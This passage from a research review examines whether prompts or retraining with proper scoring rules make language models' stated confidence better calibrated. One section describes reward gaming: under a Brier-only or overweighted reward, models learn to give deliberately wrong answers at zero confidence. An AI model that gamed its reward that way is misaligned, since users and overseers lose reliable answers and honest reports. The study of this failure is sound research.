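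The strength of the instruction matters, though. If it made 95 a hundred times less likely, the model would write 80 for both questions and the difference would disappear again. So a prompt that works on one model could be too weak or too strong for another.

The full SteerConf method uses all five prompts. It asks each question once with each prompt and calculates

final confidence = μ · a · 1 / (1 + σ/μ),

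where μ is the average of the five ratings, σ is their standard deviation and a is the share of answers that match the most common one. If the ratings are 30, 80, 90, 95 and 100 and four of the five answers agree, the final confidence is 79 × 0.8 × 0.76, or about 48 percent.

With step-by-step reasoning, this method raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC over five question sets from 0.564 to 0.754. But Zhou, Jin and colleagues also asked each question five times with the same prompt and measured how consistent the replies were, which raised AUROC to 0.730. Most of GPT-3.5's gain therefore didn't depend on the cautious and confident instructions. For Llama 3 70B, repeating one prompt raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.652 and the full method raised it to 0.745, so the varied instructions may have contributed about half of the gain.

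### Better definitions and examples

A prompt can explain what the ratings mean instead of telling the model to lower them. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) compared 17 prompts on 11 models and ten question sets. In the basic prompt, they asked for a score that "measures how confident you are in your answer". In other versions, they asked for the probability that the answer was correct, or told the model to consider the difficulty of the task and the limits of its knowledge. Some versions included one or five examples.

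The five examples come closest to a test of "use the full range". Their ratings were 47, 89, 77, 24 and 8, which cover most of the scale and include no multiples of five. But the examples give little guidance on when to use each number. One asks which country is Europe's largest silk producer and pairs the answer "Environment of Italy" with a confidence of 89 percent.

The best prompt depended on model size. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for a probability instead of a confidence score helped most. Giving examples, asking for several guesses or combining techniques made the ratings less reliable. In the larger models, which included Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, a combined prompt worked best. It asked for a "best guess" and the probability that the guess was correct, described the sources of uncertainty and gave the five examples. With this prompt, the average gap between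 these models' confidence and accuracy was about 7 points.

To see whether the combined prompt also improved discrimination, Yang and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Here the calibration error uses squared gaps. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different ratings. It is zero for model A because all its answers have the same rating. Model B was right on 95 percent of the answers it rated 95 and 32.5 percent of those it rated 40, so its resolution is 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.375², or about 0.094.

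Resolution was low for most of the prompts, and the combined prompt raised it only slightly. Better definitions and examples therefore mainly improved calibration. GPT-4o did better than average, since its ratings for right and wrong answers differed clearly with the combined prompt.

A model may also copy the numbers in the examples, as the smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often did. Yang and colleagues therefore removed any response whose rating matched one of the examples. This keeps copied numbers from counting as variety, but it also removes any rating of 47 or 89 that the model did not copy.

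Neither this study nor *SteerConf* tested simply warning a model that it is often overconfident. Such a warning could lower the model's confidence ratings, but it wouldn't identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Supplying the number

A prompt can go further and give the model a confidence figure. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, did this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 500 school maths problems. The prompt contained a low, medium or high figure, as if an outside monitor had checked the answer. Cataneo then asked for the model's confidence in several ways. These are the average ratings when the supplied figure was low, averaging 27 percent for the base model and 25 percent for the instruction-tuned one:

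| Request | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "You MUST report X%" | 27% | 25% |
| Explain the figure, then report it | 27% | 42% |
| "Choose the LOWER value" | 90% | 25% |
| "How confident are you?" | Not reported | 65% |

The instruction-tuned model followed the direct command, but when asked an ordinary question, it stated a confidence 40 points above the supplied figure, and its ratings barely correlated with that figure (0.036, compared with 0.926 for the command). Cataneo concludes that RLHF makes models ignore outside corrections in natural conversation.

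The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. The key comparison is between the base and instruction-tuned models' answers to the ordinary question, but the results table has no entry for the base model on that question. According to a caption, the base model followed the supplied figure. When asked to choose the lower value, the base model failed and the instruction-tuned model succeeded. SFT may also explain differences between the two models, so the result can't be attributed to RLHF.

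Repeating a supplied number is also different from judging an answer. "How confident are you?" is a request for the model's own estimate, and 65 percent could be a better estimate than the supplied 25 percent. If model A reported 25 percent every time, as instructed, its ECE would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. In Cataneo's own measurements, the instruction-tuned model was better calibrated than the base model, with an ECE of 0.28 against 0.65.

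A debate experiment gave models a figure with a better justification. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions in three rounds. After each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. In some debates, a model faced a copy of itself, so the two sides' actual chances had to average 50 percent.

The models' average confidence after the opening speech was 64.1 percent when they were told only that the opponent was equally capable, and 50.0 percent when they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 50 every time, down from an average of 70. But GPT-4o mini averaged 57.1 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36.3, so the overall average of 50.0 comes partly from errors that cancel out.

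The effect also weakened during the debate. By the final speech, average confidence had risen to 57.1 percent, although a debate cannot make both sides more likely to win. Without the explicit statement, it rose to 75.2 percent. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled hardly changed its opening confidence, which was 63.9 percent, but confidence then rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1.

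The study shows that including a figure in the prompt can lower a model's stated confidence, but not whether it helps the model tell likely wins from likely losses. The AI judges often disagreed, so there was no reliable record of who had won. Their verdicts favoured the side opposing the motion about 70 percent of the time. If that advantage was real, an informed model should have put its chance of winning at about 70 percent when opposing and 30 percent when proposing. Answering 50 percent for both sides would be right on average, but a user couldn't use those answers to tell which side was ahead.

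### Asking for alternatives

Prompts can also change the task so that the model has to consider more than its initial answer. According to Michael and colleagues, getting people to think about why they might be wrong is one of the most useful general remedies for overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen tried this by telling models to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". Average confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67.0 to 70.1 percent. Confidence didn't start any lower, however, so the instruction seems to have limited the later rise without correcting the initial overconfidence.

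For factual questions, Tian and colleagues asked models for several guesses with a probability for each, and used the guess with the highest probability as the answer. This might help because the model has to generate competing answers before it rates any of them, and because their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 100 percent.

The table compares prompts that ask for one guess with prompts that ask for four on science questions. AUC here is the accuracy of the highest-rated answers, averaged over different numbers of answers kept. Unlike AUROC, it also depends on how many answers are right.

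| Model | ECE, one guess | ECE, four guesses | AUC, one guess | AUC, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.843 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.776 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

Calibration improved in all five models, often by a lot, but AUC rose slightly in two, fell in two and stayed the same in one. On questions about common misconceptions, both ECE and AUC fell in all five models. Asking for four guesses therefore lowered the ratings to a more suitable level without making them a better guide to which answers were right.

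Rescaling can reduce calibration error nearly as much as asking for four guesses. When Tian and colleagues fitted a simple correction to ChatGPT's single-guess ratings on the science questions, ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.084, compared with 0.065 for the four-guess prompt. Unlike rescaling, the prompt doesn't need a set of questions with known answers.

Later results are mixed. Zhou, Jin and colleagues asked models for five guesses and combined them with a ranking formula. In GPT-3.5, average ECE fell from 0.250 to 0.178 and AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.652, so the ratings did become more informative. In Llama 3 70B, ECE rose from 0.122 to 0.186 and AUROC fell from 0.565 to 0.541.

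A related method is to ask the model for a probability for every answer choice. A model that has to divide 100 percent among four choices can't give 95 percent to two of them, which rules out the contradictions that suggestible models produce. But it can still give 95 percent to one choice on every question. Michael and colleagues' comparison of BoolQ and SciQ is only weak evidence that this format lowers confidence.

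The evidence is better for asking the model to rate its confidence in rival answers one at a time. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's DiNCo uses those ratings to correct the model's confidence in its own answer, and it raised AUROC in all four small models. But the correction happens in a formula outside the model, so the ratings the model writes stay as high as before.

### Separating the rating from the answer

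If a model defends answers it has already given, asking for its confidence before it answers might produce a more accurate rating, because the request contains no answer for it to accept. But the model then can't judge how well a particular answer fits the question, which Gemma 3 27B appears to do when it rates an answer.

Ratings given before answering can be far below the ceiling, as they were for the open conjectures and the multiplication problems. Neither experiment compared ratings before and after answering the same questions, so the difficulty of the tasks could explain the low ratings. Leaving out the answer doesn't always lower ratings either. They stayed high when Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with filler.

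ChatGPT was less well calibrated when it rated its answer in a separate message afterwards than when it gave the answer and rating together. Tian and colleagues found that its ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia, from 0.234 to 0.340 on science and from 0.389 to 0.431 on misconceptions.

A prompt could also present the answer as someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked for the model's confidence in each choice in four-choice exam questions. The choice appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message.

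Average stated confidence was 18.1 points lower when the answer came from the user. The difference was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. This bias could help explain the ceiling, because models normally rate their own answers.

ECE fell by 17.9 points on average, almost exactly as much as stated confidence, so lower ratings alone could account for the improvement in calibration. The models rated both right and wrong choices, and only one choice in four was correct, so their ratings should have averaged 25 percent. They averaged more than that, so any change that lowered them would have reduced ECE, even if it didn't help the models recognise the correct choice.

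### Reasoning before the rating

Reasoning gives a model more to base its confidence rating on, because the reasoning text is part of the input when the model writes the number. That text may include a contradiction, a result the model couldn't confirm or two plausible answers. In Cacioli's study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B stated lower confidence after longer reasoning, although harder questions may have led to both the longer reasoning and the lower confidence.

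Reasoning can also increase overconfidence if it becomes an argument for the chosen answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents have a similar problem when they rate their own actions, because they tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. All three prompting methods in that study left the agents overconfident, but the ratings were still useful for ranking.

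Results on school maths show how easily better accuracy can look like better self-assessment. Zhou, Jin and colleagues report these figures for the neutral prompt with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | ECE without reasoning | ECE with reasoning | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.748 | 0.050 | 0.537 | 0.551 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.626 | 0.203 | 0.558 | 0.562 |
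| GPT-4 | 0.535 | 0.065 | 0.520 | 0.521 |

ECE fell sharply, but AUROC hardly changed. With reasoning, Llama 3 70B got 94.9 percent of the problems right. Adding its ECE of 5.0 points puts its average confidence at 99.9 percent at most, so the model was probably still writing 100 almost every time. Reasoning had raised its accuracy to the ceiling rather than lowering its ratings. The exact figures need some caution, because another table in the paper gives GPT-3.5 an ECE of 0.101 for the same questions with reasoning.

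Reasoning did improve discrimination on some other tasks. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.751 on questions about dates and from 0.556 to 0.688 on questions that require several facts. It stayed at 0.50 on object counting, even though reasoning lowered ECE from 0.237 to 0.049.

Tian and colleagues concluded that reasoning didn't improve the calibration of stated confidence. In their test, ChatGPT reasoned and answered first, then rated its confidence in a separate message. ECE was slightly lower on all three question sets, by 0.012 to 0.021, than when it gave a separate rating without reasoning. But ECE was higher on all three than when it gave the answer and rating together. Any benefit from reasoning was smaller than the increase in ECE from asking for the rating separately.

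The kind of reasoning may matter too. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested prompts for models that grade other models' answers. Stated confidence was best calibrated when the prompt allowed the model to express uncertainty in its reasoning and used a scale from 0 to 100.

### Which prompts add information?

An instruction such as "be cautious" is the same for every question, so it can't add information about which answers are wrong. It can only shift the ratings or, at the right strength, reveal differences that the model has already computed. The same applies to supplying a number or presenting the answer as the user's.

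Prompts that make a model reason, name rival answers or answer repeatedly produce new evidence about each question, so they have more potential to improve discrimination. The largest gains came from methods that compared several replies or several ratings. But these prompts don't always help, as the results for four guesses show.

Larger models seem better able to use complicated prompts. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the gains from examples and combined techniques appeared in models with at least 32 billion parameters and in OpenAI's models, whose sizes are not public. These prompts require a model to answer, understand the scale and follow a format at once, and smaller models can fail at any of these, as happened with Cacioli's ten-category prompt. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), larger models' ratings also correlated more strongly between differently worded requests, so they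 ranked answers more consistently, but a new wording could still raise or lower all their ratings together.

Model size doesn't predict every effect. When an answer was presented as the user's, confidence fell more in the larger Qwen and Gemma models than in the smaller ones, but less in the larger Llama. Prasad and Nguyen found no relationship between size and overconfidence in debates. Llama 3 70B got worse when asked for five guesses, while GPT-3.5 improved.

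### What prompts reveal about training

Prompts can change the confidence rating a model states, even after preference training. GPT-3.5 and the other models that Tian and colleagues tested had gone through RLHF, and prompts lowered their ratings or improved their calibration. Preference training may still have contributed to the high ratings. Developers also train these models to follow instructions, so a model could learn to sound sure by default and still give lower numbers on request.

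We can't identify the cause from a failed prompt either. The instruction may be too weak or too complicated, or the model may have no better estimate to report. A habit from pretraining or SFT could be just as hard to override with a prompt as one from preference training.

Preference training and confident SFT examples could each teach a model to write 60, 80 and 95 with probabilities of 0.015, 0.15 and 0.83, as in the earlier example. If an instruction made 95 half as likely relative to the other numbers, both models would still write 95 most often. If it made 95 a hundred times less likely, both would write 80 about 86 percent of the time. Their responses would show how strong the habit is, but not which kind of training produced it.

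Finding the origin requires giving the same prompt to a model at different stages of training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of their six models. They asked for a percentage for each of the four choices, without the chat format that normally marks the user's and the model's turns. ECE was higher after instruction tuning in all six models, rising from an average of 0.39 to 0.55. Adding the chat format to the instruction-tuned models raised the average to 0.61.

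This is evidence that training after the base stage makes stated confidence worse. But the base models were already badly calibrated, and the test measured a model's confidence in every choice, not only the one it would have picked. The tuned versions had gone through SFT as well as any preference training, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made stated confidence worse.

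## Can retraining remove the ceiling?

Retraining changes a model's weights, while prompting doesn't. If retraining with a different reward moves the ceiling where instructions failed, the ceiling isn't a fixed limit on what the model can report, and ordinary training at least helps maintain it.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Rewards for correctness alone don't depend on stated confidence. Researchers can change that by adding a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score with a minus sign:

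reward = −(c − outcome)²,

where c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

−[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the term before it is zero only when c equals p. The best rating is therefore p, the true chance of being right.

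Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Stating 0.6 confidence gives an average reward of −(0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = −0.24. Stating 0.95 gives −(0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025) = −0.3625, because the small gain when the answer is right doesn't make up for the large loss when it is wrong. PPO-C's reward, by contrast, is linear, so the best rating is always at one end of the scale.

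This reward requires only that each answer be marked right or wrong, so nobody has to know p. But a model's stated confidence can match p only as far as the model can tell answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. A model that can't do this at all, like model A from the first section, can only learn to state its overall accuracy every time, so evaluating retraining requires AUROC as well as ECE.

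### Adding the score to a correctness reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and added the Brier term, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). When the stated confidence equals p, the answer's true chance of being right, the expected total is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

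The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set in which each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. Two thirds of the training questions were missing one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, it had to reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty in writing, and then rate its confidence. They trained another copy of the base model with a reward for correctness only.

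| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Right | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 93% |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 100% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 65% |

RLCR removed the ceiling on these questions with almost no loss of accuracy, and the ratings became a useful guide to which answers were right. The figures for the correctness reward match those of a model that writes 100 every time. That reward may not have caused the whole rise from the base model's level, because Damani and colleagues obtained the two models' ratings differently. They asked for a rating in the base model's prompt, but for the other model they added an unfinished sentence about its confidence after the answer.

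The model's written ratings were constant, but the average token probability of the same answers still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.72, slightly higher than that of RLCR's written ratings.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effects of the reward and the prompt. When they gave the correctness-only model the full instructions for analysing its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09. In this close comparison, retraining improved calibration far more than prompting did, although a different prompt might have worked better.

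The method also worked on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, the RLCR and correctness-only models both got about 73 percent right, but ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 without it.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The point for correctness is essential. With the Brier term alone, a well-calibrated model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This is highest when p is 0 or 1. Being certain of a right answer is difficult, but any model can get the same reward by giving a nonsense answer and stating zero confidence in it.

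Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that this happens in practice. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four question sets with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. Training with a logarithmic score alone had the same effect. When trained for correctness, the same model got 95.4 percent of the easy problems in one maths set right.

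Giving the Brier term too much weight can cause a milder version of the problem. If the term counts double, the expected total is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On those questions, a deliberate wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than an attempt. Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy: right | Medium: right | Hard: right |
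|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR's reward) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the formula implies. But the same reward barely affected accuracy on one maths set and reduced it to almost zero on another, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

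Tan and colleagues then compared eight rewards that give a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and a small Gemma 4 model. Some of the rewards penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. The models' confidence ratings generally shifted in the expected direction. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was most overconfident after training with the correctness reward, but it was well calibrated on maths problems after training with RLCR's reward. Cacioli had found this model and six others at the ceiling on trivia.

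A sound reward still doesn't guarantee successful training. On the easier problems in a second maths set, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 53.1 percent right when trained with the correctness reward but only 33.1 percent with the reward that most favoured underconfidence, even though that reward in theory gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

### Ratings for each sentence of a long answer

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single confidence rating for the whole answer isn't very informative. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B to rate their confidence in every sentence from 0 to 10. Both models had been at the ceiling in Cacioli's study.

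One version used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model answer the same prompt several times and makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Its reward was a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score. The other used preference training with DPO. Each pair contained the same text twice, once with ratings from a fact-checker and once with random wrong ratings, and the copy with the fact-checker's ratings was always preferred.

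These results are for Llama rating sentences in biographies, which were not in its training data. The ECE is a variant that allows for partly correct sentences. The rank correlation is 1 if the ratings put the sentences in the same order as the fact-checker and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.241 | 0.012 |
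| SFT on fact-checked ratings | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| GRPO | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| DPO | 0.073 | 0.656 |

SFT taught Llama which sentences deserved higher ratings but left the numbers badly calibrated, while GRPO and DPO improved both the ranking and the calibration. GPT-4o supplied the fact-checks for both DPO training and the evaluation, so the DPO model may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's verdicts. That can't explain the similar result for GRPO, because a copy of the model being trained did the fact-checking during GRPO training.

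The DPO result agrees with Leng and colleagues' finding that preference training can improve confidence ratings when the preferences cover the ratings themselves. This matters for the human-preference explanation because the algorithm pushes ratings upwards only if the preferences do.

### How the initial habit hampers later training

Reinforcement learning can reward only the ratings a model writes. If the model almost never writes 60, training has few chances to reinforce that rating, even when it would earn a higher reward than 95.

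In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examine the "confidence prior", the spread of confidence ratings a model gives before calibration training starts. They sampled ten responses per maths problem from Qwen3-8B, a small Gemma 4 model and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B. In all three models, fewer than 5 percent of the ratings were below 0.5, and even the ratings of wrong answers clustered near the top of the scale.

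A short formula shows why this slows learning. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes rating i, u_i the expected reward for that rating and J the model's current average reward. The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards rating i, is

π_i · (u_i − J).

Suppose the model can write only 60 or 95 for the earlier answer with a 60 percent chance of being right. If it writes each half the time, its average reward is −0.30125, and the push towards 60 is 0.5 × 0.06125, or about 0.031. If it writes 60 only once in a hundred times, the average reward is −0.361, and the push is 0.01 × 0.121, or about 0.0012. Switching entirely to 60 would raise the average reward more in the second case, but the push is about 25 times weaker.

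Sampling makes this worse. Damani and colleagues generated 32 responses to each training prompt. If a model states 60 percent confidence in 1 percent of its responses, about 72 percent of groups of 32 would contain no such response.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. During training, the number of different ratings per question stayed low, and ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on MinervaMath, a hard test, than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. In their own tests on eight maths benchmarks, however, average AUROC was 0.719 for the original model and 0.824 after RLCR. Their conclusion that the model only moved probability between a few frequently used ratings, without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones, is therefore too strong.

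### A supervised stage first

To give the model a wider range of ratings to start from, Wang and colleagues add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. If q is the share of correct answers and z is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the target rating for that response is

0.5q + 0.5z.

If the model gets a question right 30 times out of 50, the target is 0.8 for each right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one. The average target is still 0.6, but the model also learns to rate its right answers above its wrong ones.

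Two further steps prevent side effects. The model solves many of the questions either every time or never, which makes 61 percent of the targets exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues select equal numbers of examples for every target value. They also train the model on both the reasoning and the rating in correct responses, but only on the rating in wrong ones.

The table shows averages over eight maths benchmarks and eight others, which cover trivia, reading comprehension and general reasoning. All the training used maths problems.

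| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination gave the best result in every column. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other reinforcement learning methods. Starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC with all four, on maths and on the other tasks, though the smallest gain in AUROC was less than one point.

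CalibSFT also helped when the model had to choose between "low", "medium" and "high" instead of writing a number. With these labels, RLCR's AUROC on maths rose from 0.736 to 0.796, so the benefit doesn't come only from breaking a habit of writing particular numbers.

### Teaching Gemma 3 4B to state its own consistency

A supervised stage works only if the examples include low ratings. Cacioli learned this from a failed experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, in which Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a target rating, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten.

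Following the pre-registered plan, Cacioli kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets. After training, 98.4 percent of the ratings were at the ceiling, slightly more than before, and AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509. Under the rules set in advance, the project should have stopped there.

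Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 729 that the model had never answered correctly. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, and the share of ratings at the ceiling fell to 49.8 percent. In a control run, Cacioli shuffled the same confidence targets among the questions, and AUROC was only 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on matching each target to the right question, not just on training with low numbers.

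The retrained model gave nearly all its answers a confidence rating of either 5 or 95 percent. Of the 494 answers it rated 5 percent, 22.3 percent were right, and of the 498 it rated 95 percent, 77.1 percent were right. Both ratings were too extreme by more than 17 percentage points. A user who checked every answer rated 5 percent would catch about 77 percent of the mistakes, but would have to check half of all the answers.

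Some of the information was already in the original model's activations. A linear probe on them reached an AUROC of up to 0.837, higher than that of the retrained model's written ratings. This supports the idea that Gemma's ceiling arose partly because its written ratings did not reflect what the model had already computed.

The successful run is weaker evidence than a pre-registered result, because Cacioli designed it after seeing the first run fail. It also used only one model and one random seed. Accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2 to 49.7 percent, so the training changed the answers as well as the ratings. The wrong answers in the training data can't fully explain this drop, because accuracy had fallen by about as much in the filtered run.

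### How far the gains carry over

Models retrained for calibration usually remain better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, but the improvement is smaller than on the tasks they were trained on. Damani and colleagues tested models trained on HotpotQA on six other question sets. Average ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR. The RLCR model's average confidence was at most 77 percent, so the ceiling didn't return. But when the model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidence ratings for them often added up to more than 100 percent.

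The subject of the training data also matters. AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.68 after RLCR training on HotpotQA but 0.60 after training on maths. Supervised training alone may carry over less well to other tasks. In Wang and colleagues' study, CalibSFT lowered ECE on the other tasks but also reduced AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so the ratings were lower but less informative. Adding RLCR reversed the drop in AUROC.

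Cacioli's retrained Gemma had an AUROC of 0.616 on MMLU exam questions, up from 0.535. Its measured accuracy also rose from 54.2 to 77.4 percent, which is hard to attribute to training on trivia. The retrained model answered in a different format, and Cacioli used a different program to read its answers, so these results need replication.

All the retrained models had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models often start with more varied ratings. If Wang and colleagues are right about the role of the initial habit, this should make calibration training easier, but these experiments don't test that.

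### Why a cure doesn't identify the cause

These results show that the reward used in training can maintain or remove the ceiling. They don't show that preference training created it, because the same treatment works both on the instruction-tuned models Tan and colleagues used and on the base model Damani and colleagues used, which had no preference training.

That base model counts somewhat against the human-preference explanation. Its average confidence on HotpotQA could have been as high as 93 percent, and its ratings barely differed between right and wrong answers. Like other Qwen base models, it may have learned from chat models' text, but it gave very high ratings without a separate preference stage.

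Successful retraining can't settle the question, because the formula for the training push includes the probability of each rating, the expected reward and the current average, but not how the model came to have those probabilities. If one model learned to write 95 from human preferences and another from confident examples, and both write it equally often on the same answers, a Brier reward pushes their ratings in the same direction with the same strength.
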